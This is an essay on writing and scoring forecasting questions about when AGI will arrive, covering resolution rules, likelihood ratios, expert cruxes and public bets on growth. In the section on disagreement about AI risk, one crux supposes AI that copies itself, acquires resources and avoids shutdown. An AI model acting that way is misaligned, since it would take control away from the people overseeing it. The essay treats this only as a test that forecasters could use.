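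Other people made a milder version of the same mistake. In a survey run by AI Digest, a group that publishes explanations of AI progress, 421 people forecast what the figure, then about 0.4%, would be at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast was 2% and the result was about 0.6%. Some expected more than 5% because they thought job losses and fears about safety would alarm the public. Metaculus (2025) asked for the figure in January 2028, and its forecasters' estimate was once 19.3% but has since fallen to 11.7%. Even that would be roughly a tenfold increase in little more than a year.

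Manifold, a site where people bet play money on questions, has a copy of AI Digest's question, and the copy has unusually careful rules. It uses the average of the latest four months, so one odd poll can't decide the result by itself. If Gallup creates a separate category for AI, the judges would add the two categories' figures as long as the categories didn't overlap.

Even so, the rules could be more precise. Gallup rounds to whole percentages and prints an asterisk for anything under half a percent. For the four months from June to September 2026, its table has two asterisks and then 1% twice. The average is 0.5% if an asterisk counts as zero and 0.75% if it counts as half a percent. Those averages fall into different answer ranges on Manifold, so the winning answer can depend on how an asterisk is counted.

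### Other ways questions go wrong

Claims about causes are the hardest to settle. A company that blames redundancies on AI may be hiding poor sales, since investors would rather hear about efficiency. Another may have replaced people with software and kept quiet to avoid bad publicity. A count of job losses "due to AI" therefore mostly measures what employers choose to announce. A forecaster can instead predict the number of jobs, accepting that a recession might produce the same result, or predict that an official body will name the cause. For example, State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) includes a forecast that an American regulator or stock exchange will attribute an abnormal share-price move to orders from AI agents. The attribution could be wrong, but people can check whether it was made.

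Forecasters often predict that AI will be able to do something somewhere, when readers care about whether people will commonly use it. Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, give a 70% chance that by the end of 2029 an AI will be able to make a full film comparable to a big-budget production. The AI counts even if it isn't available to the public, as long as somebody confirms that it exists. That is a reasonable question about capability, but the answer could be "yes" even if nobody had watched such a film.

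Some measures also have a ceiling. In December 2025 Ren and Khoja gave an 85% chance that an AI would score over 90% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, by the end of August 2026. Epoch AI cites estimates that 5–10% of the problems are faulty, so a perfect programmer might score only 90–95%, at most five points above the threshold. Surveys of AI use have a ceiling too. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 67% of Americans already use AI at least a few times a month, so a prediction that "most people will use AI" has already come true, and the figure can rise by only another 33 points. Hours of use per week would have no such ceiling in practice.

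Words such as "frequently" cause trouble because people assume their meaning is clear. *AI 2027* said that by late 2025 companies would frequently update their models. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) counted this as broadly right because companies were releasing models faster. A reader who had imagined retraining every day or week commented that the scenario "never specified" the word. Predicting updates "at least once every three months" would have prevented this disagreement.

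Comparisons with people can also be ambiguous. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) had to judge whether AI could play Pokémon or a similar video game at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. Claude Opus 4.7 finished one of the games in May after several months and about 112,000 steps, and a newer model finished another in June in about 50 hours. Both succeeded if finishing is enough, but probably only the newer model did if speed matters. Including a time limit in the question, such as 60 hours, would have removed the ambiguity.

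"Automated" needs a starting date as well. *Long list of AI questions* notes that, in a sense, people have already automated more than 99% of labour, because most of us no longer farm. Its questions therefore refer to the kinds of work people did in 2023. Without this rule, a forecaster could count every new job as proof that nothing had been automated, or ignore new jobs entirely.

The source used to settle a question may change before the deadline. Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted that AI agents would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, by mid-2025. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) compared this with scores on a revised version, OSWorld-Verified. It then acknowledged in a correction that the tests were different but argued that they were interchangeable. A score above the level predicted for August appeared on 3 October, from a system that used ten runs. Whether the forecast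 was right depends on which version of the test counts, whether a delay of a few weeks matters and how many runs a system is allowed.

The source meant to settle a question can also disappear. AI Digest asked people to forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of the risk that its models could manipulate people. OpenAI removed that category in April 2025, so nobody could score the forecasts. Official statistics are much less likely to disappear this way than company ratings, company announcements or leaderboards.

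The baseline given in a forecasting question can be out of date. The same survey told people that three AI companies were together earning $4.7 billion a year, a total that relied on an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. By the end of that year the companies were earning about $6.4 billion. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The old figure explains a small, though avoidable, part of that error. Epoch AI calculates that even the correct baseline, with growth at the top of the range many people assumed, would have given only $19.2 billion.

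### Comparing published question sets

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has ended with a list of predictions since 2018. According to State of AI Report (2026), each prediction should have a named event, a threshold and a deadline, and the wording is never edited afterwards. The report grades its own predictions as hits, partials or misses and gives a reason for every grade, so readers can find the weak verdicts, of which there are several.

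One 2023 prediction was that an AI-generated song would reach the top ten of the American Billboard Hot 100 or Spotify's Top Hits 2024. The forecasters scored it as a hit because one song "already did this" and another reached number 27 in Germany. If a song had already done it, there was nothing left to predict, and 27th place in Germany meets neither condition. Another prediction was that investors would put more than $100 million into dedicated AI alignment organisations, which work on making AI systems do what people intend. The forecasters scored this as a hit when Anthropic raised up to $4 billion, but Anthropic also builds and sells some of the most capable models. A third prediction received partial credit, although the reason given was "Not yet, but there's still time".

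Of the ten predictions from 2025, five were graded partially correct. Most of the five combined two or more events. One was that a cyberattack using deepfakes or AI agents would trigger the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the UN. The Security Council did discuss AI risks, but no attack had prompted the discussion. Another was that opposition to data centres would "sway" some of the November 2026 elections, and it had to be graded before anyone had voted. Splitting combined events into separate predictions and waiting for the data would have removed much of the need for partial grades.

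Their list for 2027 includes both the best and the worst wording. Anyone will be able to check whether Visa or Mastercard has introduced a dispute rule that assigns liability for purchases made by AI agents. Another entry says only "AGI 2027," without stating what would count as AGI.

Ren and Khoja define their questions more carefully. Many of the 34 began on Manifold, and most have a paragraph or more on what would count. Their question about whether world GDP will double within a four-year period by the end of 2040 needs little explanation, because economists already publish the figure. Other questions leave a lot to judgement. For example, AI "hallucinations", or made-up facts, count as a roughly fixed problem if people "widely" acknowledge that AI systems with internet access almost never produce them, if the systems cite sources reliably, or if they improve enough on a company's own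 tests. The question gives several ways to reach "yes" but doesn't say what would count as "no", so a generous verdict is likely.

Whether a prediction about politics has come true can depend on which poll is used. Ren and Khoja give an 85% chance that by the end of 2028 AI will be "at least as big a political issue as abortion", but they don't name a poll. In Gallup's table for September 2026, technology and abortion both have 1%, so by that measure the prediction has already come true. Ren and Khoja also give a 45% chance that AI will be one of voters' top five issues before the 2028 election. Manifold's *Will AI be among the top 5 most important issues for voters* ranks issues by the share of people who tell Gallup that an issue is extremely or very important to them. That removes most of the doubt about how to settle the question, unless Gallup leaves AI off the list of issues it reads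 out.

| | Ren and Khoja | State of AI Report | *Long list of AI questions* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | 2026 to 2060 | About a year ahead | Mostly 2024 to 2050, a few to 2100 |
| Probabilities | One for each question | None | None |
| Who decides | Usually unnamed, but a named mathematician for two questions | The report's authors | Often a resolution council |
| Main weakness | Terms such as "widely acknowledged" | Joined events and lenient grades | Many questions without data |

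All three sets are mainly about AI systems and the companies that make them, and have little on households, schools or hospitals. Official statistics can fill much of that gap. For example, one Metaculus question is whether employment in American finance, insurance and professional services will fall by more than 1% in any single month before 2030. Government figures can settle it, but the answer would still be "no" if those industries lost 0.9% of their jobs every month for a year, or about a tenth in total. A threshold for the fall over a whole year would be better.

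### Ten finished questions

All the predictions in the table are about the United States and are judged by the same rules. The judge uses the figures on the source's website on 30 September of the following year, including any revisions. If a pollster has dropped a question, another national poll with the same wording counts, and either side may pay for one. If no such poll exists, the prediction is void. The judge counts an asterisk in Gallup's table as 0.25% and adds any new category for AI to the one for technology. Since the last verdicts are due in 2037, the two sides should name a judge and two substitutes now.

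Several thresholds are halfway between the values that seem likely if AGI arrives early and if change is slow. Employment fell to about 75% in the worst years after the 2008 financial crisis, and its threshold is a little below that, so an ordinary recession probably wouldn't reach it. The figures for employment and housework come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

The question about medical scans measures trust. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading scans. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone, while 81% wanted both and 14% wanted only the human. Since people were already assuming the AI was more accurate, a better AI would not by itself change their answers.

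| Year | Area | Prediction | Source | Present value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Work | At least 40% of workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete | Gallup's poll of workers, as reported by Saad | 27% (2026) |
| 2028 | Home life | At least 50% of adults use chatbots for one or more of eight health reasons | Pew Research Center | 34% (June 2026) |
| 2028 | Institutions | From September to December, an average of at least 5% name technology or AI as the most important problem | Gallup | 0.6% (June to September 2026) |
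| 2031 | Work | Since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by at least 30% relative to the least exposed | Update of the Stanford study of ADP payroll records | 13% (mid-2025) |
| 2031 | Home life | At least 15% would rely on AI alone to read a medical scan if it were proven more accurate | Quinnipiac University Poll | 3% (March 2026) |
| 2031 | Institutions | Four-year institutions have fewer than 390,000 computing students in autumn | National Student Clearinghouse | About 530,000 (2026, preliminary) |
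| 2036 | Work | Over the year, an average of 74% or less of people aged 25 to 54 have a job | Bureau of Labor Statistics | About 80% (2026) |
| 2036 | Home life | People spend an average of 1 hour 40 minutes a day or less on housework | American Time Use Survey, Bureau of Labor Statistics | About 2 hours |
| 2036 | Home life | At most 65% of adults went to a doctor or other professional for health information in the past year | KFF | About 80% (February 2026) |
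| 2036 | Institutions | At least one state lets software represent a client in court with no lawyer responsible for it | State laws and court rules | None (2026) |

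## Choosing questions whose answers separate short timelines from long ones

A question can have a clear threshold, a deadline and an impartial judge and still reveal nothing about when AGI will arrive. A prediction tests a claim only if people who reject the claim would give the prediction a different probability. The likelihood ratio measures how different the two probabilities are:

likelihood ratio = chance of the outcome if the claim is true ÷ chance of the outcome if the claim is false

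An outcome supports the claim if the ratio is above 1, counts against it if the ratio is below 1, and is no evidence either way if the ratio is 1. The further the ratio is from 1, the stronger the evidence.

### Why a quiet year proves little

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2031. She thinks unemployment among recent graduates has a 30% chance of passing a set threshold by the end of 2028 if AGI is that near. If it isn't, she puts the chance at 10%, because an ordinary recession could have the same effect. These numbers are invented, but they show how the arithmetic works. Out of 100 possible futures, she expects:

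| | AGI by 2031 | No AGI by 2031 | Total | Share with AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate unemployment passes the threshold | 12 | 6 | 18 | 67% |
| It doesn't | 28 | 54 | 82 | 34% |
| **All futures** | **40** | **60** | **100** | **40%** |

If unemployment passes the threshold, her probability of AGI by 2031 should rise from 40% to about 67%. If it doesn't, her probability should fall only to about 34%. The same result follows from a formula that is quicker to use:

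new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A 40% chance is odds of 2 to 3, or 0.67. High unemployment has a likelihood ratio of 30 ÷ 10 = 3, which raises the odds to 2, about a 67% chance. Low unemployment has a ratio of 70 ÷ 90 = 0.78, which lowers the odds to 0.52, about a 34% chance.

The two answers have such unequal effects because graduate unemployment is a lagging indicator. It rises only after employers have bought AI systems, reorganised around them and stopped hiring. Even among the 40 futures with AGI by 2031, graduate unemployment stays below the threshold in 28. A quiet job market at the end of 2028 should therefore lower this forecaster's probability of AGI by 2031 by only six percentage points. If she had instead said that high unemployment was 90% likely with AGI so near, the same quiet market would have cut her probability to 7%, because the absence of an outcome is strong evidence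 against a theory only when the theory made that outcome very likely.

The chance of the outcome if the claim is false is easier to get wrong than the chance if it is true, because people who believe a claim spend less time imagining the alternatives. If the forecaster forgot about recessions and wrote 2% instead of 10%, she would mistakenly raise her probability to 91% after seeing high unemployment. She can check her estimate by counting how often graduate unemployment passed the threshold in the decades before modern AI.

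She also cannot expect the test to raise her probability on average. Her two possible new probabilities, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is, average to exactly her current 40%. If she expects the evidence of the next two years to make her more confident overall, she should be more confident now.

### Counting one cause several times

Suppose graduate unemployment passes its threshold, law firms halve their intake of trainees, and fewer students choose computing. Considered alone, each outcome has a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying the three ratios gives 27, which would raise the forecaster's probability from 40% to 95%.

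Multiplying is legitimate only if the outcomes are independent once we know whether AGI is near. These three aren't, since a recession could cause all of them. Once graduate unemployment has jumped, law firms are likely to cut their intake whatever happens with AI. Say the chance of that is now 90% if AGI is near and 80% if it isn't. When both have happened, the chance that students avoid computing might be 95% and 90%. The combined ratio is then:

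3 × (90 ÷ 80) × (95 ÷ 90) ≈ 3.6

The forecaster's probability rises to 70%, only three points more than after the unemployment figures alone.

Sceptics can make the same mistake in the other direction. Someone who finds ten statistics that haven't moved, each with a ratio of 0.78, and treats them as independent would cut a 40% probability to 5%. But if all ten depend on employers adopting AI, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten, and the probability should end up only a little below 34%.

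Two of the ten finished questions proposed for 2028 to 2036 are linked in this way. If technology companies stop hiring beginners, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations will fall, and so will the number of computing students. A forecaster using both questions should either state the probability of the second given that the first comes true, or group predictions by their likely cause and count each group once.

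### Would ordinary life in 2028 count against short timelines?

People who expect AGI soon often say that daily life will look normal until shortly before it arrives, or even afterwards. They argue that AI companies use their best systems on their own research first, because they most want to speed up research and because code is easier to check than nursing. On this account, the important changes happen inside a few companies while everyone else goes to work as usual. Critics reply that this claim is compatible with any evidence, since people who hold it can go on expecting AGI soon whether or not jobs disappear.

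The two best-known camps looked for a near-term test and found very little. In July 2025 one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* and Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, attended a two-day workshop. They tried to find strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to fail. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the joint essay that resulted, lists what both sides expected:

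- AI might outscore human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028.
- At the end of 2029, AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website.
- In early 2029, people would probably still be doing most jobs, and the world would look basically as it did in 2025.

The *AI 2027* side agreed with the last of these "only barely", and several of its members have since moved their dates earlier. But as long as both camps give an ordinary 2028 a similar probability, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. So an ordinary 2028 would not refute short timelines, as the critics say, and nobody can cite ordinary life as a sign that the theory is on course.

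Evidence could count against the view that AI will change AI research first, though its critics conclude otherwise. If the view is right, AI research has to speed up well before AGI arrives, and someone with access to the AI companies can measure whether it has. Defenders should therefore give a sign to look for before AGI, and a date by which its absence would lower their confidence. Without the date, they can push the prediction back each time the sign fails to appear, and the critics would then be right that no evidence could count against the view.

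Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project listed values that its *AI 2027* scenario implied for the end of that year. AI would make software research at the leading company 1.9 times as fast, and that company would have annual revenue of $55 billion. In one version of the forecasters' model, AI would also succeed 80% of the time on coding tasks that take a person about three working weeks. But the forecasters guessed that even these measures would not make them highly confident about whether AI would start to take over its own development in 2027.

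That is honest, but it leaves out two numbers a critic needs: the probability of a 2027 takeoff if all three values came in on target, and the probability if none did. It also sets no rule in advance for mixed results, so a supporter can cite the research speed and a critic can cite the time horizon. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic is about twice its historical rate is close to the scenario's 1.9, although the measures differ. METR's time horizon for public models, 27 hours at a 50% success rate on a harder set of tasks, is far short of three working weeks at 80%.

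Matches between a story and the news are even harder to weigh. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) calls the parallels between the scenario and events up to April 2026 unnerving. In the scenario, training an AI to write code also makes it a good hacker. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had developed its hacking ability in much this way, through general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. In the scenario, the American defence department also signs contracts directly with the leading AI company, and in July 2025 Anthropic signed one worth $200 million.

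Someone who expected AGI in 2060 could have predicted both events, since better programmers find more security flaws and defence departments buy useful software. A reader looking for matches will also notice hits more easily than misses. FutureSearch moved its median date by only one year, from 2032 to 2031, for AI that outperforms the best company's engineers at coding. That small shift is a sensible response to many striking details with likelihood ratios not far above 1.

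### The "normal technology" view under the same test

Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar problem. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they call their thesis a very weak claim that many readers find "almost tautological". They say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough announced tomorrow should change people's minds about it. If so, neither laboratory results nor a 2028 in which daily life looks ordinary would count as evidence for or against the thesis.

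Narayanan and Kapoor accept some tests of their view. According to the joint essay, the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful if companies build and deploy "strong AGI" within a decade, meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can. In their own essay, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction is especially useful because people and AI systems can answer the same questions and be compared with a simple score. However, neither prediction is about how fast AI spreads, so Narayanan and Kapoor could be wrong about both and still be right about jobs.

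According to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan has also said that he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. That deadline is weeks away. As with graduate unemployment, one result would tell us more than the other. A reliable assistant would be strong evidence against his view, because he thinks it unlikely, while a clumsy one would be only weak evidence for it, because the *AI 2027* forecasters were prepared for clumsy assistants as late as 2029. A list of errands and a required success rate would make the test easier to settle.

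Suppose a defender of short timelines wanted to meet the critics' demand. She might choose the speed of AI research and write:

> By 31 December 2028, an independent organisation that has examined a leading AI company from the inside will report that AI progress there is at least four times its historical rate. If organisations examine at least one such company during 2028 and none reports such a rate, my probability of AGI by the end of 2031 falls from 40% to 16%. If no company allows such an examination, the prediction is void.

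The 16% is based on an 80% chance that such a report appears if AGI will arrive by 2031 and a 30% chance if it won't. The 30% is fairly high because AI might become excellent at AI research and remain poor at law or management, as Karthik Tadepalli suspects. If the report does appear, her probability rises to 64%. She should name at least one further sign that doesn't depend on a company's consent, because otherwise a company's refusal to admit inspectors could keep her forecast from being proved wrong.

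### Asking experts what would change their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested a systematic way to find informative questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of short-term forecasting. They were looking for questions that would help predict whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, so the results don't apply directly to AGI dates, but the method would work for those too.

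Each interview lasted about an hour. The expert first gave a probability for extinction. The interviewer then asked for an event by an early date, often 2030, that was at least 10% likely and would greatly change that probability. The expert then imagined that the event had happened and named another one for a later date, and so on. The result was a conditional tree, a diagram in which each branch shows how likely an event is and what the probability of extinction would be if it occurred. The researchers promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions. They turned the answers into 75 questions with full rules for settling them.

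Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and 13 questions went on to a longer survey, with about 20 minutes for each. McCaslin and colleagues scored the questions by "value of information", which combines how far an answer would move someone's belief with how likely that answer is. The score is the share of a person's uncertainty about the final question that the answer would remove on average, from 0% for none of it to 100% for all of it. The invented question about graduate unemployment would score about 5%.

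| Question | Deadline | Uncertainty removed, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes over a million deaths that nobody intended, and experts judge that the world's response has not noticeably reduced the risk | 2050 | 6.3% |
| AI systems prevent many people from voting, travelling or using their money, the internet, or certain housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.6% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% |
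| An AI passes the Turing test on which two technologists made a public bet | 2030 | 0.3% |
| Machines match human intelligence | 2040 | 0.1% |

The last two were among the most popular AI questions on forecasting sites. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in forty. Popular questions are often about events that people find interesting in themselves, so it is not surprising that they are poor clues to other outcomes.

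The ranking is much less secure than the general result. The 3.6% for the question about people losing access to voting or money comes mostly from one superforecaster, who gave this a 0.5% chance but would have raised the probability of extinction a hundredfold if it happened. The groups also found different questions informative. For the four experts who rated it, the question about machines matching human intelligence removed 4.2% of the uncertainty, about 30 times as much as for the superforecasters.

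Guessing what would persuade other people worked badly. The researchers asked five colleagues who knew the experts' views well to choose questions on their behalf. For 2030, the colleagues' ratings were nearly the reverse of the experts'. The experts' second-favourite question, about AI systems buying goods or services on their own, was one the researchers had picked at random from the bottom half of the list. Someone who expects short timelines and wants to convince sceptics should therefore ask them what would change their minds before choosing a test.

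The study also gives an example of linked outcomes. Superforecasters rated four alarming events separately, and on average the events would have multiplied their probability of extinction by about 13, 1.9, 23 and 2.4. Multiplying these together gives a factor of about 1,400, which would raise their starting estimate of 0.25% to an impossible 350%. Seven of them later considered all 16 combinations of the four events happening or not. If all four happened, their average probability would rise 10.7-fold, from 0.94% to about 10%. A few extreme answers inflate the separate multipliers and exaggerate the contrast, but it still shows why a forecaster should ask about combinations directly.

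The method is expensive, and the sample was tiny. It also measures how much people say they would change their minds, and nobody can check this until the events happen. A smaller version would be practical for AGI by 2031. Five people on each side could name two signs that might appear by the end of 2028, and everyone could give three probabilities for each sign: that it happens, that AGI arrives if it does, and that AGI arrives if it doesn't. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) already uses linked pairs of questions like these for the extinction study.

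### When the two sides look for a test together

In a related experiment, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read background material, argued on a private forum and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's position. The typical sceptic put in 80 hours and the typical worried participant 31.

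The two groups barely converged. The sceptics' median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's went from 25% to 20%. Several participants attributed the changes to outside events, such as governments' response to GPT-4. Each side could state the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap.

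The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for "cruxes", questions due mostly by 2030 whose answers would change people's minds. Rosenberg and colleagues judged them partly by "value of discrimination", which is how much closer together the two sides would be, on average, once they knew the answer. The medians for two of the cruxes show what makes a question useful:

| By 2030 | | Worried group | Sceptics |
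|---|---|---|---|
| **Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown** | Chance of this | 25% | 1% |
| | Risk of catastrophe if yes | 25% | 1% |
| | Risk of catastrophe if no | 23% | 0.1% |
| **American economic growth averages over 4% a year from 2023** | Chance of this | 25% | 10% |
| | Risk of catastrophe if yes | 25% | 0.1% |
| | Risk of catastrophe if no | 25% | 0.1% |

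The answer to the question about economic growth would not change the typical participant's view of the risk in either group, even though the two groups disagreed about growth. The question about dangerous abilities was among the best found, because the sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but would respond to a demonstration. Even so, its answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents, which was 22.7 percentage points, by only about 1.2 points, or 5%.

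Faster growth would be much better evidence of AGI than of catastrophe. The worried group and the sceptics both already gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, so faster growth would have done little to settle their disagreement. They differed more about timing and about what AI would do. The worried group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, compared with 2450 for the sceptics.

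An answer in 2030 also leaves 70 years of uncertainty about 2100. An answer in 2028 should reveal more about whether AGI will arrive by 2031, because only three years remain. That gives some reason to hope for better than 5%, though the failed workshop on *AI 2027* shows that a shorter horizon doesn't guarantee it.

### Stating in advance what would reverse a verdict

Forecasters can state in advance what evidence would change their minds without calculating any ratios. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that, among other things, AI would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. In *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), a forum user called Edison graded the predictions, with substantial help from the AI model Claude, and listed evidence that would change the grades.

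| Prediction | Grade in June 2026 | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| AI outpaces college graduates across knowledge work by 2025 or 2026 | On track | "Wrong" if, by the end of 2026, leading models can't finish most typical entry-level tasks without a human tidying up |
| The computing power and efficiency behind AI keep growing on trend | On track | "Wrong" if the next generation is more than a factor of ten below the trend, or a major company abandons the approach |
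| Freely available models fall far behind | Wrong | "Open" if they are more than about 18 months behind for two generations running, or if their strength comes largely from copying leading models and companies manage to block that |
| AI does an AI researcher's work by 2027 | Open | "Wrong" if no system has automated a "meaningful" share of AI research engineering by 1 January 2028 |

The condition about entry-level tasks is the most useful of these because it has a near deadline and judges finished work instead of test scores. The favourable grade rests partly on those scores, so a model could keep them high and still lose the grade. But Edison doesn't say who will choose the typical tasks, and the verdict at the end of this month could depend on that choice. Edison admits that "meaningful" is vaguer and asks readers to help define it before the deadline.

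Four of the eight predictions have no condition that would reverse them, including the one that the American government will start a formal AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The conditions for the others only test whether Aschenbrenner was right. If AI still can't finish most entry-level tasks at the end of 2026, his prediction about graduates fails, but someone who expects AGI in 2031 still doesn't know how much to lower their probability. A complete commitment needs to state both the evidence that would change the forecast and the new probability.

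### Four kinds of question, ranked

The probabilities below are rough judgements for a forecaster who starts at 40% for AGI by the end of 2031. The last column uses McCaslin and colleagues' measure. The 30 occupations are the random sample in the model definition of AGI, which requires a system to do at least 27 of them.

| Kind of question | Example | Chance if AGI comes by 2031 | Chance if it doesn't | 40% becomes, if yes | 40% becomes, if no | Uncertainty removed |
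|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials of whole jobs | By the end of 2029, AI does at least 10 of the 30 occupations for a month each without help | 60% | 10% | 80% | 23% | 22% |
| Speed of AI research | By the end of 2028, inspectors report progress at four times the historical rate | 80% | 30% | 64% | 16% | 19% |
| Lagging social statistics | By the end of 2028, graduate unemployment passes the threshold | 30% | 10% | 67% | 34% | 5% |
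| Tests that both sides expect AI to pass | By the end of 2028, AI outscores human experts on nearly all the leading tests of 2025 | 98% | 95% | 41% | 21% | Under 1% |

Trials of whole jobs come first because they are closest to what AGI means, and a system that did well only at AI research would fail them. They are also the most expensive, since someone has to pay for months of work in 30 occupations and find employers willing to take part. The speed of AI research is nearly as informative and available earlier, and it is the best choice for finding evidence *against* short timelines. The difference between 22% and 19% is too small to matter, given how rough the probabilities are.

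Tests that everyone expects AI to pass are the least useful for separating short timelines from long ones. A failure would be dramatic, but it is so unlikely that the forecaster can't expect to learn much from the test. Most news about AI progress consists of results from such tests.

Social statistics are more informative in questions with later deadlines. If AGI arrived in 2031, employers would have had time to react by 2034, so low graduate unemployment that year would be stronger evidence about timelines than it would be in 2028. By then, however, a panel could have settled whether AGI had arrived, without needing the statistics. Most of the ten finished questions still use social statistics because they test whether AGI changes ordinary life as quickly as many of its forecasters expect, which no trial inside an AI company can establish early.

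## Checking stated beliefs against bets, market prices and personal plans

A forecaster who publishes a 40% chance of AGI by 2031 risks little beyond embarrassment. One who bets on that number, or uses it to decide how much to pay into a pension, loses money if it is wrong. If people's bets, investments and plans don't match their published probabilities, they may not quite believe them, or something other than belief may be governing their choices, and it is hard to tell which.

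### Bets on growth and employment

In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet that AI would soon cause explosive growth. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho took the other side. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if inflation-adjusted American GDP per person, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, is at least 15% above its highest level from a year or more earlier. Because the comparison is with the earlier peak, a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, with growth of 15.4% in the year to 2030, would be very close to that threshold.

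MacAskill staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000. Someone who cares only about the money breaks even when the chance of winning is:

own stake ÷ (own stake + opponent's stake)

MacAskill stands to win $40,000 or lose $10,000, so he breaks even if the chance of such growth is 10 ÷ 50, or 20%. His acceptance suggests that he puts the chance above 20%, and Moll's suggests that he puts it below. The bet doesn't show how far apart their estimates are. If MacAskill thinks the chance is 35%, he expects to gain 0.35 × $40,000 − 0.65 × $10,000, or $7,500, and Moll expects to gain the same amount if he thinks it is 5%. They could have accepted the same terms with estimates of 21% and 19%, but each would then expect to gain only $500.

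People also bet for reasons that have little to do with AI. In May 2025 a superforecaster took odds of 2 to 1 that American unemployment would rise above 8%. He expected AI to displace workers, but he was also pessimistic about American economic policy, and he mostly wanted to put his views on record. If he wins, the result alone won't show whether AI or economic policy raised unemployment.

The writer Freddie deBoer offered Scott Alexander a bet in February 2026 that the American economy would stay "normal" for three years. As Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, quotes him, deBoer preferred economic measures because vague terms like AGI "let people move the goalposts endlessly". The forum user zeshen lists the conditions, all of which must hold on 14 February 2029 for deBoer to win. Among them:

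- Unemployment is no higher than 18%.
- At least 68% of people aged 25 to 54 are in the labour force.
- GDP is no more than 30% below or 35% above its level in February 2026.
- No occupational category has lost half its jobs.

Most of these limits are so wide that deBoer could win in a country that few people would call normal. Even the 11.9% unemployment in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario would satisfy his condition on unemployment. The limit on occupations is much easier to break, because a small category can halve without AI transforming anything. It is also the only limit on which zeshen wouldn't take deBoer's side. On the play-money site Manifold, *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* stood at 60% in February 2026. The implied 40% chance that he wouldn't win may be due more to the possibility of a small occupation halving than to the possibility of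 AGI.

Someone can also expect to lose a bet about AI's abilities and still bet against its economic consequences. In *Explosive Growth Bet*, the economist Bryan Caplan admits that he will probably lose an existing AI bet to Matthew Barnett, then offers to bet against him on economic growth. Barnett already has a growth bet with Ted Sanders on whether world output or energy use will exceed its previous peak by 30% before 2043.

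### When winning comes too late to matter

Someone who turns down generous odds on GDP per person growing by 15% in a year may still sincerely expect it to happen, because many people would be much richer in that world and $40,000 would matter less to them. Suppose a dollar is worth half as much to a bettor in that world as in an ordinary one. On MacAskill's terms, the prize is then worth $20,000 to the bettor, who needs a 33% chance of winning to break even. If a dollar is worth a tenth as much, the bettor needs a 71% chance.

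No odds are good enough for a bet on extinction, because nobody would be left to collect. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet meant to cover both disaster and plenty. Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, wins $5,000 if world output in any year up to the end of 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky breaks even if the probability of his winning is one in six. Quadrupling in 20 years takes growth of about 7.2% a year, far less than MacAskill's side needs. But neither side pays if either man dies before the result is clear, so Karnofsky can profit from a catastrophe only if both men survive it.

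Someone who expects human extinction can still benefit from betting on it if the other side pays first. In 2024 an investor who thought there was perhaps a 60% chance that humanity was doomed made such a bet with a sceptic. The sceptic immediately gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group the investor supports that campaigns to halt AI development. The investor owes €20,000 plus inflation if he or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027. Ignoring interest, he breaks even if the chance of extinction by then is 50%. Upfront payment also works for someone who expects AI to bring abundance, because they receive the money while it is still useful.

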